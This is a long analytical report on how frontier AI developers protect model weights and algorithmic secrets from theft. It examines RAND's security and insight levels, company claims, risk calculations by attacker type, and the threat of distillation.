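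- **Google DeepMind** said it had reached SL2. It gave no evidence, but he found the claim entirely credible.
- **OpenAI** said it had sufficiently reduced the risk of theft but didn't identify the attackers it could stop. He guessed that it was slightly above SL2.
- **Anthropic** claimed to be highly protected against organized cybercrime. He thought this would be adequate for its models at the time if it were true, but doubted that the company could leave out so many insiders and still make the claim.
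- **xAI** claimed that a motivated non-state actor couldn't steal its critical model information. He found this very implausible, since even Google didn't claim as much and xAI had published nothing to support it.

He also pointed out that on the day xAI made its claim, news came out that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. This is weak evidence about the security of its weights, which a company would normally store separately and guard more carefully.

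The highest estimate is the most recent. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 but doesn't explain how its author reached that figure. It does cite some measures above SL3. It counts Anthropic's rule that only approved programs may run as an SL4 measure, and Anthropic's limits on outgoing data as only progress toward one, because the network enforces them rather than hardware. But a company that has some SL4 measures still doesn't reach SL3 if it lacks a measure SL3 requires.

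The same commentary describes a breach in April 2026, in which a group of unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began a limited release. The breach shows that outsiders can use a contractor's access to get around restrictions that the developer takes seriously. It doesn't prove that Anthropic was below SL3, because using a model isn't the same as copying its weights.

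Companies probably improved their security between 2025 and 2026, but these estimates don't show that they rose from SL2 to SL3. The estimates come from different people, who had different information and may not have meant the same thing by "SL3." A more cautious reading is that the leading companies meet most of SL2 and have much of SL3's protection against outsiders, but less of its protection against insiders. Even that is uncertain, because it relies heavily on what the companies have chosen to publish.

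### Why two claims of SL3 may not match

Comparing developers is difficult partly because "SL3" on the ladder can refer to RAND's goal or to its benchmark. Many companies also fall between levels. Rounding Google's level 2+ down to SL2 hides its precautions against insiders, and rounding it up to SL3 overstates Google's security.

The claim may also cover only some of the company's models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of models that mostly stay inside the company. Researchers use "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, to test what a model can do. They also train some models to behave badly to study the behavior. A company might never formally evaluate these versions, so a policy that assigns security levels by test results could overlook them. Yet a thief who wants dangerous help would probably prefer a helpful-only model to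 the version on sale.

Companies also commonly exclude insiders from their security claims, which weakens their claims about outsiders too. As Stein-Perlman argues, many attackers can hack an employee. If a criminal gang takes over the laptop of an engineer who can copy the weights, the gang can do whatever the engineer can do. A company can't promise to stop the gang while excluding that engineer from its claim, unless it can tell when someone else is using her account.

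Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch, which both announce that they are at SL3:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "SL3" | It has implemented RAND's SL3 benchmark | It believes it could stop OC3 attackers |
| Models covered | The main model it sells | Every frontier model, including internal versions |
| Places covered | The servers that answer customers | Everywhere it keeps weights |
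| Insiders covered | All staff | Only staff who can't get access to the weights |
| Who checked | An outside auditor | Its own security team |

Alder's researchers also have a helpful-only version of the main model on a separate research cluster at SL2. At Birch, 30 engineers can each copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

A gang of ten professional hackers would probably fail to steal the weights from Alder's customer servers. It would have a better chance at the research cluster, which holds a more dangerous version of the same model. Birch would probably stop the gang if it attacked the servers directly, assuming Birch's security team has judged its own work correctly. But the gang could instead send deceptive emails to the 30 engineers until one gave up control of an account.

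A dishonest engineer at Birch could copy the weights without the gang's help. At Alder, an engineer who runs the customer servers couldn't copy the weights alone, but a researcher on the other cluster might be able to.

Neither company is at SL3 in RAND's sense. Alder's main model is effectively at SL2, because a thief needs only one copy and the research version has nearly all the same abilities. Birch doesn't meet the SL3 goal because it leaves out insiders with access. Alder's claim has better evidence than Birch's but may be more misleading. Its auditor confirmed that the customer servers are secure, and a reader could easily assume the audit covered the whole company.

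Both companies could fix this with a slightly longer announcement. Alder could report SL3 for its customer servers and SL2 for research. Birch could say that it aims to stop OC3 outsiders, that its claim doesn't cover staff with access, and that it has only assessed itself. A shared control list would have both companies implement the same measures, which would help with the first row of the table, but they would still need to agree on which models, places and people to include.

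### Would publishing a level help thieves?

Companies have some reason to keep their level private. A company that announces it is at SL2 tells criminal gangs that they have a fair chance of getting in. A public table of every developer's level would also show thieves which of several similar models is easiest to steal. Disclosure probably helps gangs that have to choose their targets carefully more than it helps the top states, which can investigate a company's defenses themselves.

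A published security level gives the intended strength of a developer's defenses without identifying their weaknesses. Companies already publish more detail than that. Amazon, for example, names its encryption standards, presumably because it decided that this wouldn't help attackers much. Disclosing weaknesses is riskier than describing strengths, so it would make sense to publish the level, what it covers and who checked it, and to share the auditor's detailed findings only with the company and perhaps a regulator.

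One of the systems that Mitch and colleagues outline is an industry-run certification scheme. In broad terms, a company would register its model, assess itself, and then go through an outside audit and a committee review. If it passed, its certification would appear in a public registry, which would show outsiders who had passed without revealing how to break in. The organizers could suspend or remove companies that stopped complying.

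The drawback is that companies could choose not to join. Mitch and colleagues expect that the organizers might set lenient requirements to attract members. A company with poor security, which outsiders most need to know about, would also have the most reason to stay out. If most of its competitors joined, its absence might become a warning, but only if the certificate were hard to get. Otherwise, the company might simply not have wanted to do the paperwork.

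The worry about box-ticking is harder to answer. If customers or regulators reward companies for reaching SL3, they give companies a reason to spend money on whatever auditors count, even if something else would do more to stop a thief. Independent ratings can create the same incentive. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well on their criteria by promising an outside audit and then hiring an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise or independence.

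A company that vaguely promises "appropriate" security can also neglect what matters, and outsiders are less likely to notice than if it had claimed a specific level. Many of the measures at the lower levels, such as keeping weights off laptops, are worth taking.

The risk grows at higher levels, where experts disagree about which measures work. A better check at these levels is to have outside testers try to steal the weights, as RAND recommends. After fixing any weaknesses the testers found, a company could publish the date and result of its latest test alongside its level. Outsiders would learn far more from "SL3, but testers reached the weights in one of four attempts last spring" than from "SL3" alone, though the company would find it uncomfortable to announce.

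## Should the required level follow the model's hazard or the attacker's interest?

Outside testers can help show whether a company has reached SL3, but not whether SL3 is enough for its model. A developer could base the required level on the model's hazard, so that the level rises with the harm a stolen copy could do. It could instead base the level on attackers' interest, requiring protection against whoever would try to steal the model, even if they wouldn't do much harm with it.

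The model's hazard and the attacker's interest often lead to the same required level. A model that could plan attacks on another country's power grid would be most dangerous in the hands of a state, and states are also the most likely to steal it. The two lead to different levels when the people a model makes dangerous aren't the people able to steal it. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a deadly pathogen. A small terrorist group would gain a lot from it but probably couldn't break into a well-run company. A major state could break in, but may already employ biologists who know more than the model. Setting the level only by the possible deaths would require very strong security, perhaps SL4 or SL5, while setting it only by the terrorists' hacking skills might require just SL2.

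A model can also attract attackers without being very hazardous. For example, one that designs excellent computer chips but knows nothing about weapons poses little danger to the public, yet several states would very much want it.

### Google's reasons for each level

The reasons that Google DeepMind gives beside each threshold in version 3.1 of its framework rely very unevenly on the harm from a theft, the likely thieves and the cost to innovation:

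| Threshold and level | Harm from a theft | Likely thieves | Cost to innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift: 2+ | Could be very high, because some of these threats are hard to defend against | Those who gain most are unlikely to be as capable as OC3 groups | Not mentioned |
| Cyber uplift: 2+ | Automated defense and social adaptation would limit it | Well-resourced states might be interested | Higher levels are probably not worth it |
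| Harmful manipulation: 2+ | Would develop slowly, and society could defend itself | Not mentioned | Counts against expensive security |
| ML R&D acceleration: 3 | Could help a thief build more powerful models, though the weights provide only part of the speedup | An unspecified "threat actor" | Counts against very expensive security |
| ML R&D automation: 4 | Could quickly lead to far more powerful AI, perhaps with catastrophic results | Anyone with enough computing power | Worth accepting |

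The CBRN weapons threshold is the only one where Google bases the security level on the thief's ability. The hazard alone would justify more security, but Google sets the level at 2+ because the people who would benefit most from the model have little ability to steal it.

The argument is plausible. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes the kind of person such a model might help as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. That budget is a twentieth of the $1 million RAND allows for an OC3 operation, and most of it would have to go on the weapon. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these frameworks, accordingly proposes that developers make it highly unlikely that a terrorist could obtain the weights. He doesn't ask them to stop states from stealing this kind of model. (He discloses that he is married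 to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

But RAND also classes insiders with significant access as OC3, so a poorly funded group with one sympathizer on the research staff could be an OC3 threat. Level 2+ includes some precautions against insiders, but Google's written reason doesn't cover this case, or the possibility that a more capable thief steals the model and the terrorists get it later.

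For cyberattacks, Google recommends level 2+ even though it accepts that states may want the model. A level based on attackers' interest would be closer to SL4. Google bases its recommendation on hazard instead, and argues that defenders would use AI to find and fix flaws, so a stolen model would do less damage than it first appears.

Adaptation works better when defenders know about the theft. Google describes it "as a response to exfiltration," but if a state copied the weights in secret, nobody would have a reason to respond. Defenders might still improve if similar models were already on sale, because they would be preparing for attacks by paying customers.

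In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky is less confident that defenders would win, especially in the short run. He suggests that a developer whose model dramatically improves hacking should study its effect on attack and defense before releasing it widely. Depending on the result, the developer might need security strong enough to stop groups with state-level support. He adds that stealing one generation of a model might make it easier to steal the next. Still, he thinks the case for very high damage is weaker for cyberattacks than for some other threats. His main example, the 2017 NotPetya attack, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, while he considers trillions plausible for a biological attack.

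For manipulation, Google relies on the harm being slow enough for society to respond, and doesn't mention thieves. That may be true of a gradual loss of trust in the news, but it is less reassuring a month before an election.

Karnofsky instead considers what a thief would gain. If developers prohibit using a highly persuasive model for political persuasion, the people who do so will mainly be those who ignore the rules, including anyone who has stolen the weights. To prevent that, developers would have to stop theft by fairly determined states. Or they could let everyone use the model for political persuasion, which would reduce a thief's advantage and the security required. But he warns that this could make it easier to turn money into political power.

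For the two ML R&D thresholds, the actors who could do harm with a stolen model are mostly the same ones who could steal it. Automated researchers are of little use without a huge number of chips, and mainly states and large companies have that many. Karnofsky therefore wants security that would withstand well-resourced attacks by strong espionage programs. He worries that a state-backed program could start far behind, steal one model, and catch up, or perhaps pull ahead by spending more on automated research or taking fewer precautions.

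Google reaches a similar conclusion for full automation without naming states. It stops at level 3 for the lower threshold, reasoning that the speedup comes from combining models with a company's workflows, so the weights alone are worth less. This is fair, but a thief with a large staff could probably build its own workflows.

CBRN and cyber therefore have the same recommended level for almost opposite reasons. For CBRN, the harm is large but the likely thieves are weak, while for cyber, the thieves are strong but Google expects the harm to be limited. New evidence could undermine one reason without affecting the other. For example, if defenders turned out to be slow at fixing flaws, the cyber level would look too low, but the CBRN level would still depend on whether terrorists had found a better way to get the weights.

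Karnofsky also sets separate thresholds for two biological threats that Google's mapping doesn't distinguish. One covers models that help novices make basic weapons, and the other covers models that bring moderately resourced state programs up to the standard of top experts. He wants the second kind of model protected against state-supported theft, because the people who would gain most from it work for states. Google's critical threshold covers help for "low to medium resourced actors," so a model that mainly helped a government weapons program might not clearly meet it.

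### Adding up the risk

A simple model can combine the two bases. For each attacker, multiply the chance that they try to steal the weights, the chance that they succeed against a given security level, and the harm if they do. Then add the results:

R(L) = Σ tₐ × sₐ(L) × hₐ

R(L) is the risk at security level L, summed over every attacker a. For each attacker, t is the chance of trying, s is the chance of success, and h is the harm. The attacker's interest mainly affects t, and the model's hazard affects h. Raising the security level reduces s and may also reduce t by discouraging some attackers.

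Multiplying separately for each attacker avoids the common mistake of combining the harm the most dangerous group could do with the skill of the best hackers when these are different people, as they are in the pathogen example.

Suppose a non-state group and a state might each make one attempt on the pathogen model. The numbers below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units:

| Attacker | Chance of trying | Success at SL3 | Success at SL4 | Harm | Risk at SL3 | Risk at SL4 |
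|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state group | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| State | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | | | 1.90 | 0.25 |

Moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the risk by 1.65. At SL3, the state has an 18 percent chance of ending up with the weights, and the non-state group has a 1 percent chance. More than half of the benefit still comes from stopping the non-state group, because its success would do 20 times as much harm as the state's.

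Now suppose the non-state group has a 10 percent chance of getting a copy if the state steals the weights. The expected harm from a theft by the state rises from 5 to 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15. The total risk becomes 3.70 at SL3 and 0.55 at SL4, so moving up a level now cuts it by 3.15. Over 70 percent of that reduction comes from making theft by the state less likely, even though the state would do little harm with the model.

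With these numbers, the state is the larger source of risk at SL3 even if the chance of a leak is much smaller, as long as it is above about 0.6 percent.

The model leaves a lot out. It allows each attacker only one attempt, and it counts some harm twice, since a group that gets a copy from the state no longer needs to steal its own. Nobody outside a few intelligence agencies could estimate with much confidence how likely each attacker is to try, and RAND doesn't attach probabilities to its levels. The example is mainly useful for showing which assumptions a developer has to defend. A developer that follows Google's reasoning on CBRN weapons has to believe either that states won't steal the weights or that their copies will almost never reach anyone else.

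### Would a thief pass the weights on?

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief would profit from selling access to a stolen model, which is the most obvious way for the model to spread. A state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, so customers would have little reason to switch. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that offers better value than anything on the market.

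Public resale would also be risky for the thief. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* describes how a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If a suspicious new service appeared, the developer could enter the phrase to find out whether it was running the stolen model.

Neither obstacle would prevent a private sale. Someone who sells the file to three buyers needs no data center, and the developer cannot type its phrase into a private copy. The buyers would need chips, but running a model for a few people takes far fewer than serving the public.

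A state has good reasons not to share the model, because it would lose its advantage if others had it, and terrorists with a biological weapon might use it against that state. For deliberate sharing, 10 percent therefore looks too high. But the weights could still leak, since they would be only as secure as the state's own computers and staff. For example, the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly developed EternalBlue, one of the two main tools behind NotPetya, to break into Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then published it, and other states' hackers used it in attacks around the world.

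This case shows that a very capable agency can lose a valuable file, though one case can't establish how often such leaks happen. More people would probably use model weights than a secret hacking tool. A few percent chance of a leak per theft seems reasonable, and in the example that would be enough to make the state the bigger concern.

A frontier model's weights would be easier to contain than a hacking tool, which fits in an email, because they take up terabytes. But if the state had made a smaller version to run on fewer chips, that version would also be easier to leak.

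A thief could also cause harm without passing the weights on. Karnofsky worries that theft gives an advantage to people willing to run powerful models with few precautions. Google similarly argues for protecting models that speed up AI research because a thief might deploy them without adequate oversight.

### Models that states want anyway

States may try to steal a model that doesn't meet any hazard threshold. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* predicts that states will increasingly target AI developers, partly for military advantage and partly for industrial espionage, because the companies hold valuable intellectual property. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that the trillions of dollars invested in American AI won't matter if China can steal the weights.

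On a strict hazard basis, this wouldn't justify a higher requirement, because the theft would mainly hurt the developer.

The right security level for a model depends partly on whose interests the rule is meant to serve. In the policy memo *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino argue that the US government should help protect the most advanced models in proportion to the national security risk. They warn that stolen weights and related assets could let adversaries reproduce American capabilities and shorten their own research. For someone who shares that concern, a rival state's progress is itself a harm. If this concern raised the harm from a theft by the state from 5 to 50 in the first example, moving to SL4 would cut the risk by 8.4, about five times as much as before. Someone in a neutral country might not count a more even race between the United States and China as a harm.

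Commercial value also matters to people who care only about catastrophes, because a general-purpose model combines many abilities in one file. A state might steal the pathogen model for its coding ability and get the biology as well. If the model then leaked from the state's servers, terrorists would have both.

The best argument for considering the attacker's interest is that attackers may want a model for reasons unrelated to the hazard being assessed. This is a serious problem for Google's reasoning about CBRN. Google considers whether the people who would gain the most dangerous help could steal the model, but it should also consider who would want the model for other purposes. Several states would probably want a leading company's best model, regardless of what it knows about pathogens.

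Anthropic's reason for leaving the strongest outside attackers out of ASL-3 has the same gap. If the model adds little to the harm a state could already do, that justifies a low estimate of the direct harm from the state, but it doesn't account for the harm others could do if the state's copy leaks or is stolen.

### When anyone can download a similar model

If people can already download an equally dangerous model, stealing another one adds little harm, so Google may lower its recommended security level in such cases. The relevant measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm that wouldn't have happened without the theft.

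Suppose the harm in the leak example is spread evenly over two years, and a comparable open-weight model appears eight months after the theft. Anyone who wanted to cause harm could then use the open model instead, so the theft adds only the first eight months' harm, a third of the total. The benefit of moving to SL4 therefore falls from 3.15 to 1.05.

Eight months isn't an extreme assumption. Bengio and colleagues put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry as a whole seven to eight months behind the American frontier. States would also have less reason to steal a model they could soon download or build themselves, which would lower the risk further.

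But the gap can be larger than these figures indicate. Rosen and Covino point out that companies' internal models are often more capable than the ones they sell, so a thief who steals an unreleased model gets a longer head start. An open model and a closed model with the same benchmark scores can also differ in how dangerous they are, especially if only the open model's developer filtered the training data.

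Delaying a theft also helps more against some threats than others. A software company can fix many flaws in eight months, but a government is unlikely to finish building defenses against engineered pathogens in that time. Google justifies its cyber level by arguing that defenders will adapt, so higher security isn't worth the cost. But defenders need time to adapt, and keeping the model from attackers can provide it. If defenders will adapt, a theft does less harm in the long run, but a few months of delay become more valuable.

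A danger may be serious enough to justify better security for closed models but not a ban on open ones. Karnofsky thinks some risks could be like this, because publishing weights has large benefits for the world, while a stolen copy mostly benefits the thief. A government could therefore require SL3 for one company's model and let another company publish a similar one without contradicting itself, though the requirement would become less useful once the open model was out.

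### What too much protection costs

In principle, Karnofsky would require an expensive safeguard only if it prevents more expected damage than it costs, including the cost of delaying useful applications. The example shows how close that calculation can be. If one unit of harm is worth $10 billion, an attack by the non-state group would do $1 trillion of damage, which is low for a pandemic. Suppose moving to SL4 costs $20 billion in equipment, lost research time and delayed products:

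| Assumption | Damage prevented by moving to SL4 | Worth $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| The state never leaks its copy | $16.5 billion | No |
| The state leaks its copy to the non-state group with a 10 percent chance | $31.5 billion | Yes |
| The same, with a comparable open-weight model after eight months | $10.5 billion | No |

The model's hazard is the same in all three rows. Whether SL4 is worth the money depends on guesses about a foreign state's security and about when someone else will publish a similar model.

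By February 2026, Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, led the work on its new policy, and become more skeptical about weight security in particular. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay defending the policy, he still considers protecting weights extremely important but is no longer sure it should be a company's top security priority. Anthropic's focus on weights, and especially on limiting how fast data can leave its systems, may have taken effort away from duller improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

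He also sees no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed programs within about two years without pausing AI development or restricting its models so much that it would nearly amount to a pause. He thinks it would be a mistake for Anthropic to slow down that much alone, because some competitors would take advantage. This is a reason to doubt that a company will adopt SL4 or SL5 by itself. It's a weaker reason to think that the level is wrong, since he accepts that the whole industry might need it. He is also defending a decision he was responsible for, at a company that stricter security would slow down.

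Brundage calls people who hold the strongest form of this view "security doomers." They think developers either can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states or could do so only by slowing research too much. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he calls their view reasonable, since attackers have enormous resources and need to succeed only once. But he thinks protection is sometimes worth it, and that weights are a particularly good thing to protect.

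*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that a developer's security level matters even if the best-resourced attackers can still get in. The example supports this, since SL4 removes most of the risk even though the state still has a 10 percent chance of success.

A company can limit the cost by preparing for a high level without adopting it yet, as Nevo proposes for SL5. AI Lab Watch suggests starting with the parts that AI won't soon be able to speed up. Preparing first makes sense if the hazard is still uncertain. If the company's models turn out to be less dangerous than it feared, it will have wasted some money but can stop before the most disruptive steps.

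Strong security could also encourage countries to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that if a rival can easily steal the winning model, a country gains less by winning and loses less by coming second. Better security makes the lead last longer, so both countries may rush harder to get it. The essay presents this as a possibility and doesn't claim that it outweighs the benefits of security. A secure lead can also help safety, because the leading country can use some of its extra time for safety work.

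Tying expensive security to hazard can also put pressure on the people who judge the hazard. Karnofsky says that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, because it would have had to pause or slow down. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. The evidence is often ambiguous enough for such pressure to affect the conclusion. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, he says, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

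If the attackers' interest decided the required level, a company would have similar reasons to underestimate it. But outsiders may be able to help more with that judgment. Rosen and Covino propose that the NSA extend its voluntary work with industry to AI developers, to help them detect and analyze threats. An intelligence agency probably knows more than any AI company about which states are trying to steal models. But it can't always share what it knows, and it may weigh a rival state's progress more heavily than the public would.

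## Algorithmic secrets and other assets outside a weights-only ladder

RAND's 2024 ladder, which runs from SL1 to SL5, grades only how well a developer protects its model's weights from theft. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and source code. It also covers only one of the three properties that security specialists usually want for important data, which is confidentiality, meaning that the wrong people can't read the data. It doesn't cover integrity, meaning that nobody can secretly alter the data, or availability, meaning that the right people can use it when they need it.

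In July 2026, RAND covered some of what the weight levels leave out, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a separate ladder for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Its insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the same five categories of attacker as the weight levels, which the paper renames WSL1 to WSL5.

### Why a technique is harder to guard than a file

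A description of a technique takes up far less space than a model's weights. RAND's SL4 limit allows 3 kilobytes per second for a 2-terabyte model. At that rate, copying the weights would take 20 years, but copying a 30-kilobyte description of how the developer trained the model would take ten seconds.

A thief may not need a network to steal an algorithmic secret. Experts at a RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies most large language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union presented to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945. It contained a listening device, which American intelligence didn't find until 1952. A device like that couldn't capture a model's weights, but it could pick up researchers explaining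 a new training method.

Techniques also end up in many more places than weights do. A developer can keep weights off laptops but can't easily do the same with a technique, which may appear in code, design documents, chat messages, slides for executives and notes on failed experiments. Many engineers have to understand the technique to apply it.

Researchers who change jobs take what they remember with them, and they may not know which parts their old employer considers secret. A nondisclosure agreement gives them a reason to keep quiet, but the company can't remove their knowledge when it revokes their passwords. Spies can also use elicitation, steering a friendly conversation toward a secret without the other person noticing. This may not be difficult with AI researchers, who are used to discussing their work at conferences.

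Outsiders can work out some insights from the product. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, its rivals know that the approach works, even if not the details.

### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or other desirable features. Their definition covers three stages of a model's life:

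- **Training:** architectures, training algorithms, methods for cleaning data, and findings about how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data
- **Refinement after training:** methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer
- **Use:** ways to run a model faster or more cheaply, and ways to get better results from it, such as scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks

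The second ladder therefore covers architectures and much of the source code. Neither ladder covers raw training data, although methods for preparing the data count as insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mostly leave out integrity and availability.

Algorithmic insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 that found the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using methods two years out of date needs eight times as much computing power as one using the latest. But this figure describes the whole field's progress, and researchers published much of that, so stealing one company's secrets would usually save less computing power.

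A stolen model works immediately but soon becomes outdated, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterward, as long as the thief has enough chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief without those resources might still sell the insight to someone who has them. For example, someone who stole RLHF before its inventors published it could have made all their later models much more useful, though the theft wouldn't have given them a working model.

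RAND doesn't say which insights developers should keep secret. A technique that improves medical reasoning may do more good if everyone has it, while one that makes weapons easier to build may not. RAND suggests paying particular attention to techniques that developers apply after training, because they are often cheap. A small group could use one to improve a model that anyone can download.

### How RAND built the second ladder

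RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten of the 20 experts attended, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts judged which attacks were feasible and rated how well different defenses would work. RAND compared the two sets of answers to calculate "gap scores," which showed where a proposed level was too weak or stronger than necessary. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and later asked for corrections to a draft.

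RAND lists one participant under AI research, eight under security engineering or leadership, and three under human intelligence. The group was probably better at judging how a spy would get a secret than at judging how much the precautions would slow research.

The resulting list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the 2024 list, which had 38. The four categories of conventional digital attack shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while the categories for human intelligence, physical access, and unusual ways of reaching data or networks grew from 15 to 25. These counts depend on how finely RAND divides each kind of attack, so they don't measure risk. But they show that protecting insights involves much more work outside ordinary computer security than protecting weights does.

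RAND identifies six of the vectors as new:

- former employees
- elicitation
- surveillance from outside a building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks insights

RAND says it carried over the other 38 from the 2024 report, but the lists don't match exactly. For example, the new list has no separate entries for access to zero-days at scale or for intentional backdoors.

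The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the methods, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They considered human intelligence the most serious threat. RAND refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about dividing secrets among staff and doesn't include the scores, so readers can't check how the experts rated each attack.

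### What each insight level adds

Each ISL includes the measures from the matching weight level and from the ISLs below it. The main principle is compartmentalization, in which the developer divides its secrets into groups and gives people access only to those they need.

RAND illustrates this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. A researcher on the data team needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data. How she finds out depends on the level:

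| Level | Main additions | How the researcher gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. |
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders; internal test models kept off the public internet | She opens the recipe in a company repository, as any employee could. |
| ISL2 | Informal need-to-know sharing; encrypted devices; exit procedures for departing staff | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary. |
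| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names; sensitivity labels on documents; no personal devices or removable drives; monitoring for unusual behavior by staff | Someone on the training team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The system logs the transfer and flags it for attention. |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; isolated networks; soundproof rooms; travel rules; altered documents that help identify a leaker | Two people approve the summary. Her copy has a unique marker, and software tracks any document she makes from it. |
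| ISL5 | No staff shared between the most sensitive compartments; no remote work; government clearances or similar vetting; possibly housing on site | She doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on her request, and two people bring the summary on a drive. |

Compartments mainly reduce how much a single leak reveals. Suppose 100 people know a company's full training method, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it this year. If they act independently, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Now suppose the company divides the method into four parts, each known to a different 25 people. The chance that some part leaks is still 63 percent, but the chance that all four leak is about 0.2 percent.

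The example assumes that one part is of little use without the others. That may be true of a long training process, but a company can't usefully divide a trick that takes three sentences to explain, so it can only limit how many people know it. Whoever fits the parts together also has to know more than one of them.

RAND slightly overstates the protection at ISL4 when it claims that an attacker who took over all the data team's systems would learn nothing about the training team's compartment. The summary is on those systems, so the attacker would learn at least how the recipe's results depend on the data.

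RAND thinks that developers can reach ISL1 and ISL2 with little disruption, and that ISL3 is manageable for an ordinary company. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how people work and, to some extent, how they live. Researchers would need permission to travel or publish, and those with access to the most sensitive insights would have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure. Securing weights at the same levels is also disruptive, but more of the measures apply to the machines that hold the weights.

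Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought that shielded and soundproof rooms were essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Supporters and critics of strict measures generally accepted that these were expensive, but disagreed about whether a company's insights were valuable enough to justify them.

The answer depends partly on how much secrecy slows the search for new insights. Researchers often combine ideas from several areas, which is harder if they can't talk to each other. For a company whose lead depends on finding new techniques quickly, the slowdown could do more harm than an occasional theft.

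### Strong protection for weights, weaker protection for secrets

Under RAND's scheme, a developer that wants to protect its insights should first reach an appropriate weight level, then add the measures for insights. One reason is that stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Since ISL4 includes the measures from WSL4, a developer's weight level can be higher than its insight level, but not lower.

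RAND gives the example of a developer that chooses WSL4 and ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights. A state running a standard OC4 operation would probably fail to copy the model. But ISL2 is meant to stop only OC2 attackers, so the developer should assume the state could get its training methods.

Suppose the state's own methods are two years out of date, and it would need 24 months to train an equally capable model on its chips. If the stolen methods cut the computing power needed to an eighth, training would take three months, and if they only halved it, 12 months. The state would still need data, engineers and time to make everything work, but it could catch up much sooner than the developer's WSL4 rating suggests. It could also use the methods again for its next model.

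A terrorist group would gain much less, because it couldn't train a frontier model even with perfect instructions. Combining WSL4 with ISL2 could therefore make sense for a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help people with few resources. The developer might still want to give extra protection to any technique that such people could use to make a public model more dangerous.

The combination makes less sense for a model that speeds up AI research, since the most worrying thieves have plenty of chips. Google recommends only SL3 for such models, partly because the speedup also depends on a company's workflows. But a thief could also steal those workflows, many of which would count as insights under RAND's definition, and Google's recommended level applies only to the weights.

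Romeo Dean distinguished between weights and algorithmic secrets before RAND did, in an April 2025 security forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario about very rapid AI progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite his forecast as an attempt to quantify the effects of theft, which they chose not to do themselves.

### Copying abilities through a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it without permission by sending a model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights and may be less capable, but it can acquire many of the same abilities.

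RAND considered distillation in its 2024 report. The law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of the report lists "model extraction & distillation" among the attacks specific to AI. Unlike extraction, distillation imitates what the model does without recovering its weights. RAND's 2026 list of attacks on insights still includes extraction but not distillation.

Protecting the weight file does little to prevent distillation, because a rival never needs the file. Even a strict limit on outgoing data may not prevent it. For a 2-terabyte model, the SL4 limit would allow about 25 billion tokens of text per year. Other customers would use some of those tokens, but a rival might need only a few billion.

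That is roughly the scale US agencies have described. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies consider distillation central to how these companies develop AI.

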